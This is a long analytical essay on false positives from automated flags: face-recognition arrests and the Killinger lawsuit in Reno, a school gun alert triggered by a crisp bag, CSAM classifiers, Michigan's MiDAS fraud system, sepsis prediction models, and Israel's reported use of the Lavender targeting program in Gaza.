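The ruling is strong, but its reach is limited. At this stage of a case, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Meredith hasn't found that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer can ask for immunity again when there is more evidence. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling. A detective who adds a witness's lineup choice to the match could also argue that his case is different, even if that choice was very weak evidence.

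### Killinger's lawsuit in Reno

Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver, stopped at the Peppermill casino in Reno during a break on 17 September 2023. The casino's face recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Security guards called the police, who sent Richard Jager, a rookie officer.

Killinger had a Nevada driving licence with his photograph, a UPS pay stub, a union card, a medical card and his vehicle registration, all in his own name. Jager said on his body camera that the software "says it's a 100% match", as quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. He acknowledged that Killinger might have a lookalike, but thought it more reasonable that one man had two identities. He came to suspect that someone at the motor vehicle department had helped with the licence.

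According to Biometric Update, Jager phoned his sergeant for a second opinion, and the sergeant told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle who Killinger was. The fingerprints cleared Killinger after he had spent hours in handcuffs. They were an independent check, but police need probable cause before an arrest and can't use the arrest to find out whether they had it.

The casino settled with Killinger for an undisclosed amount. In March 2026, Judge Miranda Du ruled that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest itself. The lawsuit continues over Killinger's claims that Jager used excessive force, engaged in malicious prosecution and fabricated evidence in the arrest paperwork. Du also let Killinger add the city as a defendant.

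Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but they aren't automatically liable for their employees' mistakes. Under Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), a plaintiff must show that a city's policy or custom caused the violation. City of Canton v. Harris (1989) allows claims about poor training if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) described training as the central issue that October.

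Jager's testimony may be the best evidence against the city. He said the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification and that he had made such arrests many times, perhaps hundreds. He also acknowledged that he had received no training on the subject, This Is Reno reported. City lawyers wrote that officers considered the casino's software so reliable that they asked for its help identifying suspects. In September 2025, two years after the arrest, the department explained in a training session that a match alone isn't probable cause.

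Killinger's lawyers suggest that Reno police may have made thousands of unlawful arrests this way. Fewer people may have been misidentified, because arresting the right person on a match alone could also be unlawful, and many of those arrested had probably been banned from the casino. The number is an allegation, which the city could test by reviewing its trespass arrests.

*Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* (Burt, 2026) reported in September that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had taken up the case. Its outcome could matter to businesses and police elsewhere. Police in neighbouring Sparks already use face recognition against shoplifting, according to The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting*.

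### State limits on face recognition

Several state legislatures have written their own rules. The table covers the main statutes that limit arrests based on a match or require a court's permission for some searches.

| State | Year passed | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | 2020 | A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause; police usually need a warrant for live identification or tracking |
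| Massachusetts | 2020 | Police usually need a court order to run a search, but the standard is lower than probable cause |
| Maine | 2021 | Most uses are banned; a match doesn't establish probable cause without other evidence |
| Alabama | 2022 | A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause or an arrest |
| Colorado | 2022 | Much the same as Washington |
| Virginia | 2022 | Police can't use a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, but it can help clear someone |
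| Montana | 2023 | Police usually need a warrant before a search in a serious criminal case |
| Maryland | 2024 | A match needs support from additional, independently obtained evidence |

None of these laws covers police in Florida, Kentucky or Nevada, where Dillon, Osorio and Killinger were arrested. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

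Requiring a warrant before a face recognition search protects people's privacy and stops police from searching for people out of curiosity. It does little about false positives, because the judge decides before there is a result to examine. A detective with clear video of a robbery would easily get a warrant, and the search could still return an innocent man.

Virginia's rule is stricter about arrests, barring the use of a match to establish probable cause, but it could backfire. If the detective leaves the match out and relies on a lineup, the judge will probably give the witness's choice more weight than she should. The detective could presumably still disclose the match as a reason for caution, but he has little incentive to.

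### When the second piece of evidence repeats the first

A ban on using a match as the "sole basis" for an arrest works only if the other evidence adds information beyond the match. Dillon's warrant would probably have satisfied such a rule because, according to the ACLU, police had a match and a restaurant employee's choice from a lineup. A rule that counts sources would treat these as two pieces of evidence, even though the lineup mostly repeated the match.

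Maryland's phrase "independently obtained" is better, but its meaning can still be disputed. In one sense, nearly everything police learn about a suspect comes from the match, since they wouldn't otherwise have looked at him. But if they find the stolen watches in his house, that is strong evidence even though the software led them there, because an innocent lookalike would almost never have them.

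Courts could therefore ask how likely police would have been to find the same evidence if the software had picked an innocent lookalike. Under this test, a second officer's opinion that the faces match would count for little, as would most lineups, but use of the suspect's payment card at the scene would count for a lot. Detroit adopted a version of this idea when it settled with Robert Williams. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match followed by a lineup, and they need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting him in a lineup.

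Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that police may build a case around later evidence, such as a vehicle or a confession, and leave out the algorithm that first connected the suspect to the crime. The defence then can't challenge that first step. If the later evidence is strong, such as a stolen watch found in a house search, the omission may not lead to a wrong conviction, but it still hides how police got permission for the search. Confessions need more care, because an innocent person may be under more pressure to confess if he believes that a computer has identified him.

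### Whether courts need a new rule

The case for keeping existing doctrine is that it already leads to the right result when judges apply it carefully. Gates requires corroboration when a tip can't establish probable cause on its own. Under Whiteley, police can't make up for a lack of probable cause by passing the case to other officers, and Franks covers officers who hide that lack from the judge. These rules apply to Osorio's case without a special rule for AI. Courts also don't always excuse the arresting officer. In a case described by the Institute for Justice (2025), a federal judge in Florida denied immunity to deputies who had jailed the wrong woman. They had allegedly ignored observable differences between her and the wanted person, despite having plenty of time to check. Because existing doctrine is general, it would also cover technologies that legislators haven't thought of yet.

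Critics reply that courts move slowly and mostly see the cases that went badly wrong. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) argues that judges tend to rule on one technology at a time, while executive action could set standards for all reverse searches, which start with a large pool of data and look for a suspect in it. The federal government's recent AI framework doesn't set those standards. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) calls for accountability mechanisms to guard against misuse and bias in police AI. Immunity rules make the problem worse, because an officer who makes a mistake with a new tool may be protected if nobody has sued over it before.

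Rules for evidence at trial won't fill this gap. In 2025 a committee of the federal courts published a draft rule, Rule 707, that would require a machine's output, when offered without an expert witness, to meet the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. But the rules of evidence mostly don't apply to warrant applications, and Dillon, Osorio and Killinger never had criminal trials.

The critics seem right about the incentives, though the principles in the older cases are mostly sound. Those cases lack a reliable way to get the relevant facts to the judge before she signs the warrant. A fairly modest rule could require every warrant request to disclose that software picked the suspect, what the search compared and which results pointed away from the suspect. An officer who left this out would breach a specific duty, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether he had been careless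 or reckless.

Such a rule would depend on what officers put in their paperwork, and AI is beginning to write some of it. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) notes that police reports shape decisions about probable cause, detention and plea bargains, and that language models can now draft these reports from recorded audio. An officer who signs a draft without reading it closely could swear to a mistake he didn't make. Under Franks, a court would then have to decide whether trusting the draft was reckless or only careless.

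## Automated alerts and triage scores

American police normally have to justify a home search or an arrest warrant to a judge. Many automated systems determine how fast someone responds or who comes first in a queue, usually without a judge's involvement. Gun detection software can bring officers to a school within minutes, and a benefits agency can use software to accuse people of fraud before any official has read their files. Someone can then prevent a mistaken response only by reviewing the flag and telling the people about to act what the review found.

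### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. He had finished a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

The school system uses Omnilert, a program that looks for guns in pictures from thousands of school cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

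| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Three safety officials, one of them with the county police, review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The officials who cancelled the alert caught the mistake within two minutes. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, that Omnilert's own monitoring team had already examined the image, "verified" it and forwarded it to the school system. The officials therefore corrected the company's reviewers as well as its software.

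Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the cancellation didn't stop the police. The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Principals get these messages only for awareness and are supposed to leave the response to the central security office. Kenwood's principal opened the text message on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture of Allen's hand. The investigators found that someone viewing it this way could easily miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, then called the school's police officer, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

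The cancellation was a second message that each recipient had to notice, and it did not stop a phone call made outside the Omnilert system. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department, so the department had information that should have kept its officers away. The precinct still sent a car 17 minutes later. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers looked at the alert picture after they had searched Allen, and that several concluded it looked more like a bag than a gun. They might not have drawn their guns if they had seen the picture on the way.

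A principal who thinks there may be a gun outside a school has a good reason to call the police. But fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required police involvement, so a cancellation was by far the likeliest outcome. (Some of the other alerts may have been correct in a sense, for example when a pupil had a toy gun.)

The company and the inspector general still disagree about what triggered the alert. The company blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it, while the inspector general said the software reacted to the position and angle of his hand. The inspector general also found no bias, because the software doesn't consider race. But that finding doesn't answer a question from Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, who asked whether the principal would have called the police if Allen and his teammates had been white.

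The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do". That fairly describes the software and the three reviewers, but not what happened to Allen. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, said the district had no false positives and that "principals are not security experts". The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that they all use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks after Allen's search, an alert brought police to another Baltimore County school, where they found no weapon.

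### From a photograph to a search warrant

American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes them to police. The law doesn't require platforms to search for such material, but many do.

Companies use two main methods to find images of child abuse. In hash matching, a program turns a file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already classified as abuse. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to a list for companies to use. The other method uses a classifier to look for abuse in images that nobody has reported before. Classifiers can find children whom hash matching would miss, but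 they have to infer what a new picture shows.

In February 2021, two fathers photographed their toddlers' genital infections because medical staff had asked for pictures. Their phones copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. According to the New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), a Google moderator would then have looked at the pictures to confirm that they met the legal definition of abuse material. Google closed the men's accounts and reported them to NCMEC, and the reports reached police in San Francisco and Houston.

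Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police had search warrants for everything in the Google account of one of the fathers, Mark, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator reviewed it and concluded that no crime had occurred. A Houston detective cleared the other father, Cassio, after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Those messages were independent of the flag, and neither the classifier nor a moderator could have found the same information in a photograph.

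Google's moderators had some guidance from paediatricians on conditions that might appear in photographs, but they saw no rash or redness in Mark's. They also objected to an older family video they found when they searched the rest of his account. Google stood by its decisions on both men after the police had cleared them.

Google's response to the flag also made the error harder to correct. The investigator tried to contact Mark, but Google had shut down his email and phone service, so Mark learned of the investigation from a letter ten months later. He asked the investigator to tell Google he was innocent. "There's nothing I can do," the investigator replied, by Mark's account. Neither father got his account back, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. NCMEC's 2021 count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims included both fathers' sons.

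Google now tells users that it will review an appeal against such a ban up to twice, and that they can send more information the second time. The extra information helps only if the reviewer gives it some weight, and Google had already rejected a police report in Mark's case.

An alert can also correctly identify an illegal file when the person who has it meant no harm. *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, published by 404 Media, describes how app developer Mark Russo uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google locked him out for months, even though he had reported the dataset himself. Facebook studied 150 accounts it had reported to the authorities and found that about 75% of the users had shared the images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage. EFF, a digital-rights group, cites this alongside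 figures from LinkedIn, which reported 75 accounts to European authorities in half a year and on review confirmed abuse material in only 31. The samples are small and measure different errors. Many of LinkedIn's matches were wrong, whereas Facebook's users could have shared illegal material without being the sort of people the police were looking for.

### When nobody has opened the file

A Google moderator may have looked at the fathers' photographs, but in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Judge Marsha Berzon described a case in which nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the files before police received them. In June 2015, Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to the hashes of images that employees had classified earlier. It automatically sent NCMEC a report with a category label for each file. NCMEC added the approximate location of Wilson's internet connection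 and forwarded the report to a police task force in San Diego.

An agent there named Thompson opened them without a warrant. He then applied for a warrant to search Wilson's email, describing the images in detail and writing that Google "became aware" of them. He didn't mention that a program had made the match or explain how Google had classified the originals. After searching the email account, Thompson got a second warrant, for Wilson's home, where police found a thumb drive with thousands of abuse images, including the four.

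The appeals court nevertheless ruled that Thompson had needed a warrant to open the attachments, and it vacated the conviction. Police may repeat a search that a private company has already made, but they can't go further without a warrant. No Google employee had seen Wilson's files, so Thompson learned more by opening them than Google had known. A California state court had approved the same search a year earlier. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) noted growing tension among the federal appeals courts.

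The ruling protects privacy, but its effect on false positives is mixed. Thompson was the first person to check the actual files, and under the ruling an agent in his position must persuade a judge before doing so, and the judge would have to rely on the software's match. Berzon agreed with the trial judge that more information about Google's screening might have been enough for a warrant. That would give police a reason to find out how the match was made and how often such matches are right. Companies could also have an employee open each file before reporting it, since police could then look at what the employee had seen. But many more people would then view private files, and the fathers' cases show that moderators don't always catch the error.

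### How useful the reports are

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies. It classed more than 18.8 million as referrals, which normally contain enough detail for police to act on, and more than 4.5 million as informational. These figures add up to more than the total, so the categories must overlap or use different counts. More than 10% of the companies' reports lacked the information needed to establish where the offence happened.

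The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) describes NCMEC's complaints about eight large companies. NCMEC said that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, and that Meta had failed to deal with false positives from a tool meant to catch users lying about their age. Police told NCMEC that they couldn't act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports they commented on, though officers may be more likely to comment on a bad report than a good one.

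Amazon's AI division scanned data collected for training models and sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports, none of which named a suspect or a location. Amazon staff later reviewed them and found that 99.6% were false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Nobody was accused, since the reports identified no one, but the errors did enter public statistics. NCMEC's report for 2025 gives 1.5 million reports of exploitation connected with generative AI, more than two thirds of them from Amazon. NCMEC notes Amazon's share in the same paragraph, but anyone who quotes only the 1.5 million is mostly counting false alarms. Amazon has since retracted them, and its staff now check material found on the public web before reporting it.

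Companies have an incentive to report too much. Platforms face penalties for knowingly failing to report, while police and NCMEC do most of the work of sorting through bad reports. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that at a March 2026 trial, New Mexico officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash", and a Meta executive blamed the federal reporting law.

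Cutting the number of reports could also leave children in danger. NCMEC passed more than 53,000 urgent reports to police in 2025, including ones about children in imminent danger. By August 2026, it said all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. The changes it listed were mostly better information and fewer irrelevant reports, which help police whether or not a report turns out to be correct.

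### Chatbot users and the police

AI companies face a similar choice about what people type to chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when users seem to be planning to harm others, it sends their chats to a small team of human reviewers. The team can contact police if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy.

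The best-known failure so far was OpenAI's decision not to report a Canadian user to the police. OpenAI banned the user in June 2025 after its systems flagged the account for violent content. Staff considered telling the police but decided the chats didn't show a credible or imminent plan. In February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later relaxed its criteria for reporting and said it would have referred the account under the new ones.

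It's hard to say whether the original decision was unreasonable at the time, because outsiders don't know how many other users had written similar things and never hurt anyone. But the police had information that OpenAI lacked. Officers had been to the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A weak flag from the company could have been quite useful to someone who also knew that.

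This is a good argument for referring more people, as long as the police treat a referral as a reason to check their own records and not as a finding that someone is dangerous. An officer who hears only that an AI company has reported a violent user is in much the same position as the officers at Kenwood. Missed referrals are also more visible than mistaken ones, because a shooting makes a missed referral public, while a user who is frightened by a police visit over a short story may tell nobody.

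### MiDAS and 40,000 automatic accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently, and for nearly two years the system also decided many of the cases.

MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with wage records from employers, and flagged discrepancies. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could create false discrepancies by spreading those wages evenly over all 13 weeks. For example, a woman might earn $6,000 in January and February, lose her job and claim benefits in March. The system would average her wages to about $462 a week, so she would appear to have undeclared earnings in every week of March.

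The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and offered a choice of reasons why she had thought she was entitled to the money. She had ten days to reply. The agency often sent these questions to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. If she did not reply, MiDAS classified her case as fraud.

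Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest. Someone accused of fraudulently collecting $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to protest, but someone who had missed the questionnaire could easily miss the decision too.

The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from this period:

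| How the agency had decided | Findings | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier stage of the same review covered 22,427 automatic findings and reversed 93% of them, the figure people usually quote. These are false discovery rates for accusations of fraud. Some of the people cleared may still have received money they weren't entitled to, since an honest mistake on a form isn't fraud.

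Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of those without it, but the two groups may have contained different sorts of cases, so the table doesn't show how much the staff helped. Staff still got 44% of their cases wrong. A reviewer who saw a wage discrepancy and no reply from the claimant had little evidence to judge by, and the system's own design could produce both.

The agency stopped the automatic decisions in 2015 and eventually refunded about $21 million. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had seized, led a class action. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state then settled for $20 million, nearly nine years after the first accusations.

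### Sepsis scores

Hospital staff usually use a triage score to decide whom to see first, not to accuse anyone, and a false positive may take only a few minutes at a bedside. Patients are in more danger if the score fails to flag them or if so many alerts are wrong that nurses stop responding.

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save a patient, so hospitals want early warning. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it much.

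*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

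Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one. That might be acceptable for a deadly disease, but the model also missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, which is harder to excuse. It gave useful warning for only 7% of all patients with sepsis, the 183 it flagged whom doctors hadn't already treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic's sepsis model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents. The difference came partly from how each side defined sepsis and the point from which it measured time.

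Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time based on scores from the entire hospital stay. This fell to 62% with only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than guessing, with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

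Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect an infection. The model had access to these orders, so some of its later alerts probably reflected the doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who took such an alert as confirmation would be counting her own suspicion twice, like the photo station in the earlier military example. These results come from one hospital system and the older model, so they don't show how well the revised version works.

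### Triage that saved lives

Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider, was already running a better arrangement in California. Its program predicts which patients outside intensive care are likely to deteriorate in the next 12 hours. The alerts go first to specially trained nurses at a remote centre, who read the patient's records and contact the hospital's rapid response team if they think someone should look at the patient.

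Kaiser introduced the system at 21 hospitals one after another, so researchers could compare patients treated with and without it. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied hospital stays in which the patient's score crossed the alert threshold. They compared 15,487 stays with the system running and 28,462 without it, when nobody acted on the scores. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days when the system was running.

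The study wasn't randomised, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain some of the benefit. It also can't separate the effect of the remote nurses from that of the software or the extra care patients received. But the arrangement has features that Kenwood lacked. The remote nurses see the alert first, have time to read the file, and tell bedside staff only if they think it's necessary. The bedside staff then examine the patient, which is a highly independent check on the alert.

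A 2022 study of a different sepsis program at five hospitals, by Adams and colleagues, also found fewer deaths when a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours. That evidence is weaker, because doctors may be quicker to confirm alerts for patients who were going to do better anyway. A companion study found that clinicians confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they evidently weren't just accepting every alert.

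### Who can contest a flag

Someone has to be able to reject a flag before it does much harm. Who that person is and how much time they have vary greatly across these settings.

| Setting | Who can contest the flag | When | Who has to prove what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School gun alert | Security staff; the student only when police arrive | Within minutes | Staff must see a gun before calling police, but the student must submit to a search |
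| Platform report | The user, to police and separately to the company | Often months later, after losing the account | Police need evidence of a crime; the user has to persuade the company |
| Chatbot referral | Company reviewers; the user only if police call | Before the referral, or during the visit | Reviewers must find a credible threat |
| MiDAS | The claimant | Ten days to reply, 30 to protest | In practice, the claimant had to disprove fraud |
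| Hospital alert | A doctor or nurse | At once | Nobody has to prove anything before examining the patient |

A short deadline can be fair if the people who must respond have the information they need. Baltimore County's security staff rejected the alert about Allen in under two minutes because they had the picture and knew what to look for. MiDAS gave claimants ten days, which was useless to anyone who didn't know they had a question to answer. Treating silence as an admission also shifted the burden of proof from the agency, which had the wage records, to people who might have thrown away their old payslips.

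Mark had to clear himself with both the police and Google. The police applied a standard he could meet, but Google had no obligation to accept their conclusion and would lose only one customer by keeping an innocent man's account closed. He decided that suing wasn't worth the $7,000 it would probably cost.

Hospital patients rarely need to contest a false alarm, since it results in a nurse checking on them. Patients whose scores are too low have the most need to object, but they probably don't know that they have a score.

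## How scored individuals became strike targets in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say the military used a program called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person on its list before approving them as a target. The Israeli military denies this.

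The account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who said they had used AI to find targets during the war. He shared their testimony with The Guardian before publication, so the newspaper's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) rests mostly on the same six people. The Guardian found them credible, but the only witnesses it added described how the military had picked targets in earlier wars.

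Later writers have often repeated this testimony, and one figure has changed from a maximum to a minimum without new evidence. Abraham wrote that Lavender had marked "as many as 37,000" people, but the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites the same investigation for "at least 37,000".

### Making the list

In earlier wars, a "human target" meant a senior commander whom the Israeli military was willing to bomb at home with civilians around him. Officers cross-checked the evidence of his rank, found his address and worked out when he was home. They could do this for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led fighters killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the officers said, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. But it hadn't routinely tracked junior members, so it didn't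 know who most of them were.

Lavender is a classifier, like the spam filter described earlier. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, gives examples of features such a machine could use. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The last two become much weaker evidence once a war starts, because people fleeing bombs also move house and lose their phones.

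A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he didn't consider militants. Lavender would therefore tend to give high scores to civilians whose phone use resembled that of a civil defence worker.

The officers also said the threshold for becoming a target changed. One of them, a senior officer called B. in the article, said commanders shouted at his team for more targets. On days when too few people scored high enough, the team attacked people with lower scores. At times the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

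A newspaper report gives some separate support to B.'s description of the pressure. Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), an opinion article in +972, cites the report, which appeared in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and describes a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. According to that report, the chief of staff said 1,500 targets had been struck, and when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, he answered that the military didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

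### The sample check

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the selections correct about 90% of the time. The military then gave blanket approval to use the list, and officers no longer had to ask why the software had picked someone or look at the intelligence behind the choice.

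Everyone in the sample had already been flagged, so the remaining 10% is a false discovery rate. On a list of 37,000 people it would mean

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 wrong names.

The false positive rate would still be tiny, since 3,700 is only about 0.16% of the nearly 2.27 million residents who weren't militants. (Many of those residents were small children, so the rate for adult men would be several times higher.)

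The 3,700 isn't a count of people killed by mistake, because the list kept changing, 37,000 was its peak, and the military didn't strike everyone on it. The military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, a figure that presumably includes buildings, tunnels and people.

The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If the sample had 300 names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14% because of sampling error, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 names. The bigger doubt is what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government, so an affiliated person might never have fought. One source asked whether the term covered an unpaid helper or a man who had left the group. Under a strict definition, the same sample could have produced a much higher error rate. And if the staff relied on the same surveillance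 data as the software, a misleading phone record could have led both to the same mistake.

Before the war, the United States and Israel estimated that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, according to The Guardian. A list of 37,000 names that was 90% accurate would contain 33,300 militants, more than the whole estimated force. Even if the list included every member, 7,000 of its names (19%) would belong to other people if the force had 30,000 members, and 12,000 (32%) if it had 25,000. Some of those people would have belonged to Islamic Jihad, and the estimates may have been too low, so this doesn't disprove the 10% error figure. But it suggests that the list at its peak may have been based on a broad definition of a militant, or been less accurate than the sample.

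### What a lower threshold does

The sample check measured the list's error rate at one threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise that rate, because it adds people who look less like known militants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above a high threshold and 10% of them are misidentified as militants. If a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, 30% of whom are misidentified, the full list has 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 misidentified people, or 19%.

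Officers lower the threshold when they have run out of high-scoring people to strike, so they will mostly be striking the people they have just added, 30% of whom are wrongly flagged. An average error rate for the whole list would understate the danger of striking the wrong person on the days when commanders were pushing hardest for targets.

### Twenty seconds per name

The officers said that to confirm the identity of a supposed junior militant before approving a strike, they had to check only that the target was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it didn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and added nothing beyond a "stamp of approval".

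Listening for a male voice removes some errors. If one wrong flag in five is a woman, the check passes every correct flag and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and cuts the share of wrong names from 10% to about 8%. But it can't catch a man flagged by mistake, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

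These officers said they had in effect been told to treat Lavender's output as an order, whereas people in automation bias experiments lean towards a machine's answer without any such instruction. B. said his colleagues checked more at first, then stopped after finding the system right most of the time.

Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, suggests in Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that there were too many targets to verify properly. Judging by the figures, the lack of proper verification seems to have been partly a choice. Reviewing 50 names at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which 185 officers could complete in ten days by working ten hours a day. That is a lot to ask in wartime, and half an hour may be too short to investigate anyone. But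 an officer who defended the quick reviews told Abraham that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower, and that he accepted the risk of attacking people by mistake.

### From a name to a house

Officers then entered the names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?". The programs tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when someone arrived home, and a targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. The first few thousand names included members of Hamas's elite force and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Within weeks, one source said, the programs were tracking everyone Lavender had marked.

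One officer described copying and pasting names from the target lists. Another said he had added about 1,200 people in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. The tracking list therefore included both men whom the military had good reason to call fighters and men who only had a high score. An officer who received an alert without the evidence behind the name couldn't tell which kind of man it referred to.

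The tracking also couldn't correct a mistake about a phone. If Lavender flagged a man because of calls made on a militant's old phone, and the tracking program followed the same phone, the program would correctly report that the phone was at the man's home. Officers in a 2026 documentary said that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, were also enough to set off a strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. Those words would be better evidence that the father had arrived, but they wouldn't show that he was a militant.

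A man could also leave the house again before it was bombed. Abraham reported that on several occasions houses were bombed when the target wasn't inside, because officers hadn't checked in real time. The documentary's makers say this happened in "many cases", but neither they nor Abraham gives a number.

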